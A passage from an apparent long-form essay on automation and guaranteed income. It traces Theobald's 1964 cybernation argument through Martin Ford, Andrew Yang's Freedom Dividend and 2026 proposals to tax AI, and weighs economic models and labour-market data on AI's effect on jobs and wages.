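In another footnote, Ford told his readers that the committee "did not advocate the immediate implementation of a guaranteed income" and instead proposed nine transitional policies. He was partly right, since the committee named no starting date or sum and expected the change to take time. But "instead" is misleading, because the committee wanted the country to make its "unqualified commitment" to an adequate income at once and offered the nine measures as a way of getting through the transition. Ford mentioned education, public works, housing and a larger role for unions, but not the excess profits tax or the licensing of machines, which makes the programme look milder than it was. The footnote is especially inaccurate about Theobald, who, like Boggs, had dissented from the transition programme.

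Ford proposed a guaranteed basic income to support people nobody would hire and to encourage others to start businesses. He suggested about $10,000 a year for each adult, with more for people who stayed in education longer, so that the payment would not tempt teenagers to leave school.

A revised edition of Ford's *Rise of the Robots* appeared in June 2026. In *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available*, Ford wrote that he had extensively updated the book to cover generative AI and robotics, their effects on the job market, and what people and governments could do. The revision also takes a harder line on education. In 2015 Ford had written that more schooling would "not necessarily" protect people from automation, while the publisher's description of *Rise of the Robots* (2026) states that more training and education will not work. Oneworld, the British publisher, advertised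 the revised book by listing data analysts, paralegals, writers and programmers as threatened occupations.

The underlying argument needed little revision. In 2015 Ford had proposed that a job was at risk if another person could learn to do it by studying a detailed record of everything the worker had done. Generative AI systems learn from very large records of human writing and code, so they fit this test better than most of the technology available when he proposed it.

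### Yang's Freedom Dividend

Andrew Yang took the argument to a much larger audience when he ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. He had founded Venture for America, a non-profit that trained young entrepreneurs in cities such as Detroit and Cleveland. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month, which he called the Freedom Dividend. People already receiving income support could keep it or switch to the dividend.

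Yang wanted to raise much of the money with a 10% value-added tax (VAT), which taxes the value each firm adds to a product. He argued that income tax would miss the gains from automation, because technology companies often report little profit and a self-driving truck company would employ few people. A VAT is harder to avoid because it applies to transactions. In *The War on Normal People* (2018), as excerpted by Eliason, Yang calculated that a person would lose from the plan only by spending more than $120,000 a year, since 10% of that equals the $12,000 dividend.

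For two adults and two children with no earnings, Theobald's plan would have guaranteed about $26,000 in 2018 prices, and Yang's would have paid $24,000. But the plans treat earnings differently. If the family earned $20,000, its total income would have been about $28,000 under Theobald's plan and $44,000 under Yang's, before VAT. Yang told the Carnegie Council that a basic income was "not meant to replace work".

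He also cited a Roosevelt Institute estimate that the dividend would create 4.6 million jobs. The estimate helps his case for paying the dividend but weakens his case that automation makes it necessary, a difficulty Theobald's argument shared. If extra spending can create millions of jobs, machines are not filling every opening, and tax cuts or public works could create jobs too.

Yang presented basic income as an old and respectable idea. In *Remarks at the Iowa Democratic Party Liberty and Justice Celebration*, Yang (2019) said that Thomas Paine had supported it, King had fought for it, a thousand economists had endorsed it, and the House of Representatives had "passed it twice in 1971". He also cited Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. In Next Big Idea Club's *Andrew Yang Wants to Give You $1,000 per Month. Here’s Why*, he gave the same list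 and identified the House measure as Nixon's Family Assistance Plan.

Some of these precedents were less like a basic income than Yang suggested. Paine proposed a single payment at age 21 and a pension from age 50. Nixon's plan covered only families with children, so it was not universal. The House first passed it in 1970, by a margin of 88 votes according to Remapping Debate, and passed a revised version in 1971. Yang also told the Carnegie Council that Senate Democrats had stopped the plan because they wanted more money, but he did not mention the conservatives who thought it too expensive.

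Neither Theobald nor the memorandum appears in the Iowa speech, the two interviews or Eliason's long selection from the book. Yang reached a similar conclusion by similar reasoning, but there is no sign that he took it from Theobald or the memorandum. The nearest connection is King, but Yang cited only King's support for a guaranteed income, not his remarks on cybernation.

On retraining, Yang was closer to Theobald than to most of the committee, which had put education first among its transition measures. Yang said government retraining programmes hardly worked, and Theobald, as The Nation recalled, had dismissed retraining as a piecemeal answer. Yang also wanted a new currency of "digital social credits" to reward people for coaching children or caring for elderly relatives. Theobald and Boggs had expected people to move into new forms of "work", but had not designed a way to pay for it.

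### Hidden joblessness and lost customers

Like the committee in 1964, Yang argued that the official unemployment figures missed many people who wanted work. He told the Carnegie Council that an unemployment rate of 4.2% looked like nearly full employment, but that the labour force participation rate had fallen to 62.9% and that 95 million Americans were outside the workforce.

The 95 million figure greatly overstates the problem, because it includes students, pensioners and people caring for their families. Yang's book also gives a more useful figure of 5 million people outside the workforce who wanted a job. Adding them to the roughly 7 million officially unemployed gives a rate of about 7%, compared with the committee's 10%. The participation rate was low compared with its peak of about 67% in 2000, but it was higher than in any year of the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Yang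 and the committee were right that the unemployment rate leaves out discouraged workers, but most of Yang's 95 million did not fit that description.

In *The End of the Office*, published in February 2026, Yang predicted that AI would put millions of white-collar workers out of work within 12 to 18 months. He expected the 70 million white-collar jobs in the United States to shrink by 20% to 50% over several years, a loss of 14 to 35 million. One chief executive had told him of plans to dismiss 15% of staff now, probably another 20% in two years and a further 20% two years after that. These cuts would remove about 46% of the company's workforce, but they are the plans of a single unnamed company.

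Yang then traced the effects of job losses on spending, much as Theobald had. Former office workers would have fewer shirts to launder, walk their own dogs and visit the hairdresser less often, so people whose jobs AI could not do would lose income too. Fore (2026), in *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose*, reported on a video in which Yang gave the same warning and added restaurants to the list. Yang expected less money to go to human labour overall and called for a new kind of economy that "would start with Universal Basic Income".

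Such a payment would help some of the businesses in Yang's examples more than others. The hairdresser would regain some customers who had left because they were short of money. The dry cleaner would benefit less, because people who no longer go to an office do not need clean business shirts. Yang's argument also has a gap. When a company stops paying salaries, it can cut its prices, pay its shareholders more or spend the money on AI, each of which gives someone else money to spend. Total spending falls only if the people who gain save more of the money than the office workers did. That is plausible, since rich households save a larger share of their incomes, but Yang gave no estimate.

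Yang's deadline falls between February and August 2027, so the forecast is still open. His book reported that companies expected mass adoption of self-driving vehicles to begin in 2020, but it did not. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), he also said during his campaign that technology would take the jobs of one in three American workers within 12 years, or by around 2030.

### From a dividend to a tax on AI

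In March 2026 Yang proposed a different way of raising money, telling CNBC that the government should tax AI instead of labour (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). He reasoned that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, and that a country short of jobs should not discourage hiring.

Taxing AI but not wages goes further than Yang's campaign plan. A VAT falls on what people produce as well as what machines produce, so it gives a company little reason to prefer one to the other. The AI tax would give it a reason to choose people. The nearest precedent is the committee's proposal to regulate the speed of cybernation through licensing and taxes. The tax fits less easily with Theobald's hope that machines would take over production and people would live on the proceeds.

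The new tax would also have the conflicting purposes of keeping people in their jobs and replacing revenue from individual income taxes, which raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue. The better it protected jobs, the less AI firms would use and the less money it would raise. Zak Kidd, the founder of a technology company, objected in Angelo's report that once AI is part of ordinary office work, its contribution is hard to separate from a person's. He would instead tax each task that a humanoid robot takes over from a worker, which is easier to identify.

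Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, also wants to tax AI, but he would spend the revenue on jobs for the unemployed because he thinks most Americans would rather have work than a basic income. The National Commission recommended something similar in 1966, when it asked government to act as employer of last resort. Casar argues that the present system rewards automation, because a company that replaces a worker with a machine no longer pays payroll tax on that worker's wages. His tax would fall on AI providers, with a higher rate for AI that large corporations use.

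### An ancestor and a cautionary tale

Theobald still appears in the literature on basic income, sometimes without his argument about machines. In 2020, after Yang's campaign had renewed interest in the idea, John Cogan and Daniel Heil of the conservative Hoover Institution wrote *The Economic Impact of a Universal Basic Income*. They placed Theobald in a line of thinkers, from Thomas Paine to Milton Friedman and James Tobin, who had developed the rationale for a UBI. They attributed the idea's appeal to the right to a decent standard of living, the lack of stigma and the freedom to choose how to spend the money. Their summary omits cybernation, Theobald's main reason for wanting a guaranteed income.

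The omission affects how Cogan and Heil judged the policy. They estimated that a guaranteed income at the poverty line, withdrawn at 50 cents for each dollar earned, would reduce the supply of labour by 2.6%. That reduction is a drawback when jobs are plentiful, but in the economy Theobald expected, employers would not have wanted the extra labour anyway. Cogan and Heil had good reason to assume that jobs were available, but their estimate does not test his forecast.

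Other writers discuss the forecast without crediting Theobald. Free Systems' *THE CYBERNATION REVOLUTION*, an essay in a newsletter about the politics of AI, presents the memorandum as a warning to forecasters. The essay misnames it the "Triple Threat Memorandum", names Myrdal and Pauling but not Theobald, and compares its language with what AI companies now say about work. It concludes that the experts of 1964 were "SUPER wrong", because the displacement never came and the country did not need drastic measures.

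Like Ford's chapter, the essay then suggests that this time could be different. Ford supported this with four decades of data on wages and jobs. Free Systems relied on experience with AI coding agents, and on a blogger who had built a new simulation of evolution for fun, which would have been unthinkable a year earlier. This is evidence that the machines have improved a great deal, but Theobald had similar evidence in 1964. His forecast failed because employers went on hiring people, and the essay does not discuss why they did or whether they would again.

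## How the 1960s case compares with the case from general-purpose AI

Employers kept hiring in the 1960s because the boom created work that people could do and computers could not. General-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of mental work it was not specifically built for, might also do much of the new work of this kind. People who argue from this possibility reach a conclusion close to Theobald's, but by different reasoning.

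| | The 1960s case | The case from AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work the machines take | Repetitive physical and mental tasks | Professional and research work, with much physical work later |
| Why people lose income | Firms lay off workers, who then buy less | The cost of AI limits what employers will pay people |
| Effect of more spending | Restores jobs, though Theobald and Boggs disagreed | Restores well-paid jobs only where AI cannot do the work cheaply |
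| Remedy | A legal right to an income | Dividends, taxes on AI and public shareholdings |
| Prominent supporters | Civil rights, labour and peace campaigners | Politicians, some economists and heads of AI companies |

### Which work the machines take

Theobald worried most about people with little schooling and older workers. He saw no role in the 1964 economy for teenage high school dropouts, and "increasingly little place for those over fifty-five".

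AI has advanced in a different order, improving quickly at work that is mostly not repetitive in Theobald's sense. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a software engineering test on which AI scored 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% a year later, and a 2025 study in which AI matched or beat professionals on nearly half of a set of economically valuable tasks. AI has improved a great deal since, and by the end of 2026, AI agents often finish software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades.

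Physical work has changed less. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects come easily to people but often need enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics and logic need relatively little. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a short 2025 paper, gives this as a reason why people may keep many physical jobs long after AI can do most office work.

The workers at risk are therefore different too. Schools mostly teach knowledge that people can write down, and AI learns from what people have written. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace junior staff more easily than experienced ones, who have learned much of what they know on the job.

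### Why more spending might not bring back the jobs

In the memorandum, the main cause of unemployment was a shortage of spending, which a government can fix. The stronger argument about AI is about the cost of doing a task by machine. Suppose a person can write a certain kind of report in an hour for $40, while AI would need $60 of computing. Firms would hire people, so another $1 million of government spending on reports would buy 25,000 hours of human work, or about a dozen full-time jobs for a year.

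If the computing cost falls to $10, the same $1 million buys 100,000 reports, and none of the money goes to people unless they will work for $10 an hour. If spending doubles, firms just buy twice as much computing. The report writers can look for other work, such as caring for the elderly at $20 an hour, but as more of them apply, pay for that work tends to fall. If robots could provide the care for $12 an hour, pay could not stay above $12 however many people needed care. Wages could therefore fall even if output boomed and everyone had a job.

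This is close to Theobald and Boggs's dissent, in which machines fill the new job openings. The main difference is that they expected few jobs, whereas people in this example can keep working if they accept lower pay. Mass unemployment follows only if pay cannot fall far enough, for instance because of a minimum wage or because people could not live on what the work would pay.

Several recent economic models produce falling wages of this kind. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes a small model economy in which AI firms enter the market and all fourteen people keep their jobs. Specialists' wages fall 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' wages fall 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30. But in another run, where the AI's task skills stay fixed and it becomes better at coordinating work, the number of human specialists with jobs falls from twelve to zero.

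Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and investment. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough that people always have enough work, but they collapse if machines eventually do every task. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation frees workers faster than new capital makes them productive elsewhere.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a milder result for wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all useful work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. In the long run, a worker whose tasks AI also performs earns

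wage = *A* × *α*

where *α* is the amount of computing needed to replace the worker and *A* is what one unit of computing adds to output. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 50 units and each unit could produce 40 cents of output elsewhere, the wage is $20. An improvement that halves the computing needed also halves the wage.

In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AI but stop growing with the economy. Suppose output is $100 today and workers earn $60 of it. If computing later raises output to $1,000 and total wages to $70, workers are slightly better off, but their share of income falls from 60% to 7%. Most of the rest goes to the computers' owners. Theobald's shortage of buyers need not arise, because the owners can spend the money or invest it in more computing. The problem in this model is who receives the income, since the economy keeps growing.

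### Comparative advantage, bottlenecks and the human touch

Many economists reply that people will still have a comparative advantage in something. If AI is a hundred times better than a person at research but only twice as good at bookkeeping, it makes sense to use scarce computing for research and leave the bookkeeping to the person. Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute made this argument in Semafor and expected people to move into other jobs and new industries, as they had before.

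Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect jobs, but it does not guarantee good pay. The horses in the 1966 parable presumably had a comparative advantage too, but their work became worth less than their feed. Restrepo also explains why the division of labour may not last. If AI did only research and people did only bookkeeping, research would grow with the supply of computing but bookkeeping would not. An economy that needs both would eventually use AI for bookkeeping too, and the cost of computing would then set bookkeepers' pay.

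Another reply concerns bottlenecks, the tasks without which the rest of production cannot keep growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's finding that automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every such "weak link". The paper argues that verification will be the last link. Even if AI does 99% of the work, people must still decide what they want, check the results and accept legal responsibility. If so, higher spending would create jobs for people who can do these things, and their scarcity could make them well paid. The argument gives less reason to expect work for everyone, because a few experts might check a great deal of output. AI may also learn to do the checking, as software already does for some mathematical proofs.

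Physical tasks could be a more durable bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if automating these tasks takes enough computing, people can go on doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income. The paper puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, so that capacity would match only 10,000 to 1 million brains. The comparison is crude, because a calculator can outdo a person at arithmetic with very little computing, but it suggests that the abundant computing in Restrepo's model could be some way off for tasks that need as much as a brain does.

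People may also prefer other people for some work, such as therapy, nursing or live music. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if AI were sufficiently better at the work. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want the result, but less so for a concert or a football match, where the audience pays to see people perform. It is unclear how many people could earn a living from work of this kind.

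### The labour market at the end of 2026

The overall figures show neither mass unemployment nor a revolution in production. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November while unemployment fell to 4.0%. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Theobald similarly attributed the fall in unemployment in 1964 to discouraged workers leaving the labour force, but today's labour force may also be shrinking for other reasons. The population is ageing, and the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that net immigration was near zero. He thought the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

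Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a rise of 2.1% over the full year, which is close to the average since the Second World War and well below the 3.5% that alarmed the committee. The committee's growth condition is also easier to meet now. With productivity rising by 2.1% and the labour force shrinking by about 0.6%, output needs to grow by only about 1.5% a year to keep unemployment steady, compared with about 4.4% in the later 1960s.

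The effect may be small partly because most businesses do not yet use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share using it at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that the share had reached 25.0% by December. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026 but that these firms employed 32% of workers.

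Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This count misses jobs that firms never advertise, and it may include cuts they would have made anyway. In June the bank estimated AI's net effect at about 11,000 lost jobs a month in affected industries, or less than 0.1% of American jobs over a year. Lichtenberg also reported Goldman's estimate that data centres had raised construction employment by 319,000 above its normal trend. These jobs are temporary, but they count against the strongest form of Theobald's premise, because spending on machines still creates work for people.

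The best evidence that AI affects employment concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations by how far AI could do their tasks, and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay had not changed in the same way.

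Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates for the earlier results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They acknowledge that some of the gap predates ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

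Other studies have found smaller effects or none. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, Bick and colleagues found that firms' adoption of AI had not yet reduced employment in the United States or Europe. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. However, SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. These results can all be true, because fewer openings for one age group in some occupations may hardly affect total employment.

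Weak demand is a less plausible explanation for the young workers' results than it was for the unemployment of 1963. In 1965, employers short of staff hired the least educated workers, as the National Commission's image of a queue implied. In 2026 unemployment is again about 4%, yet the gap for young people in exposed occupations has widened. This fits the view that AI is taking some new openings. But young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew, which suggests that many found other work, as the economists' reply predicts. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022.

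### What the economists signed

Economists now take the possibility of a much larger effect seriously. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a short statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. They warned that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, with risks including large-scale job displacement. They called for urgent research and for new policies and institutions (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, and Axios reported that they included figures from the left and right, among them Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen.

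The 1964 committee included fewer prominent economists than the 2026 signatories but made a bolder claim. It treated displacement as already under way and demanded an income for everyone. The 2026 signatories wrote "may" and "could", and proposed no particular remedy. In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed, called the statement "too weak" because it set out no principle for government to follow. Another signatory, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, thought AI could do 10% of jobs within a decade but considered 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years unrealistic.

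The signatures therefore show shared concern rather than a shared forecast. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked sixteen leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Eight expected no change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Another survey, reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, found that economists disagreed mainly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. Herbert Simon and Theobald had disagreed in much the same way in 1966.

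### Sharing abundance or sharing profits

Theobald intended the right to an income as a way to share abundance. He proposed extending the idea to education by paying all students a salary, which might start at age 14 and rise as they grew older. Some AI company leaders still speak of abundance. Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income" and OpenAI's Sam Altman for something similar, though Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* that Musk had said little about how his proposal would work.

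Other proposals start from the fear that a few companies will capture the gains. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member then running for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend" in Semafor. The government would tax AI use by the token, the unit of text companies use to measure it, and take shares in the leading AI firms. Payments would begin automatically when economic indicators crossed set thresholds. Bores called this an insurance policy, whereas Theobald wanted a permanent right that did not depend on the state of the economy.

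A token tax would make each use of AI more expensive, so it would slow adoption and protect some jobs, which the economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg would be a benefit. It would also reduce the output that the dividend is meant to share. Public shareholdings, the other source of money, would not raise the price of using AI, and they would pay more as profits grew. They better suit the long run Restrepo describes, in which income goes to owners, but they would pay little if competition kept AI firms' profits low.

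### What a basic income would cost

Bourne calculated that paying every American $1,000 a month ($12,000 a year) would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of the federal budget. The philosopher Karl Widerquist, a long-standing supporter of universal basic income (UBI), estimates that paying $16,000 a year to each adult and $8,000 to each child would have a net cost of $783.7 billion, or 2.67% of GDP in 2024.

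Bourne's figure counts the full payments, while Widerquist's counts only people's net gains, plus administration. Widerquist's scheme would also pay out $4.86 trillion before taxes, but he assumes a new 50% tax on other income until it has taken back the whole payment. A single adult earning $20,000 would receive $16,000 and pay $10,000 in this tax, a net gain of $6,000. At $32,000, the tax equals the payment, so the net gain is zero. Widerquist's figure better measures how much money moves from some people to others, but the government would still have to collect far more in tax than it does now, as Bourne's figure shows. The 50% rate would also come on top of existing taxes, so some people would keep very little of an extra dollar.

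Widerquist found that a poverty-line payment of this kind would have cost 9.35% of GDP in 1967, and that the share has fallen for more than fifty years. It has fallen mainly because the poverty line rises only with prices, while average incomes have grown faster. In that sense the country can afford Theobald's proposal much more easily than when he made it.

But the estimate assumes people keep earning what they earned in 2024. A single person earning $60,000 gains nothing under the scheme, but would gain the full $16,000 after losing all other income. If ten million such people lost their jobs, the net cost would rise by $160 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. The extra cost would be manageable if AI had made the country richer and the government could tax the gains, but each of those people would still be $44,000 a year poorer before existing taxes.

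### What people did with the money

People might also choose to work less. The American government tested negative income taxes in four experiments between 1968 and 1982. Philip Robins compared the results in a 1985 paper and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three weeks, and young people by about four.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped finance, ran a more recent trial in Texas and Illinois. For three years, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that, compared with the $50 group, those receiving $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Their income, excluding the payments,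 was about $1,500 a year lower.

These effects are modest. The fall in hours adds up to less than two full-time weeks a year, so Fromm was right that most people would not stop working, and Hazlitt was right that some would work less. Neither set of experiments tests Theobald's case directly, because the payments were temporary and participants lived in an economy where jobs were available. If AI made much human work worth little, whether the payment was enough to live on would matter more than a small reduction in hours.

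### Who is asking for it

The memorandum's signers included civil rights organisers, trade unionists and peace campaigners, and few had anything to gain from selling computers. In 2026 some of the best-known supporters of income schemes run the companies that sell AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called it "a general labor substitute for humans". This is a warning to workers, but it could also appeal to employers who want to cut their wage bills.

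Semafor reported that progressives were sceptical of technology billionaires' support for basic income. Their suspicion resembles Bayard Rustin's fear of a buy-off. Payments could make job losses more acceptable while leaving the companies' ownership and power unchanged.

In *From innovation to inequality*, White (2025) replies that one can be cynical about Silicon Valley's motives, but some of its fiercest critics agree with it about how profoundly AI will change work. This fairly answers anyone who rejects the forecast because of who makes it. It does not show that company leaders would support the taxes needed to fund a basic income, and White wants any such policy to also address the ownership and regulation of technology companies.

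Marinescu told Rogelberg that she feared the people who profit from AI would later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Bores wants to legislate before that happens, though an ordinary law would protect the payments less than the constitutional right Theobald proposed would.
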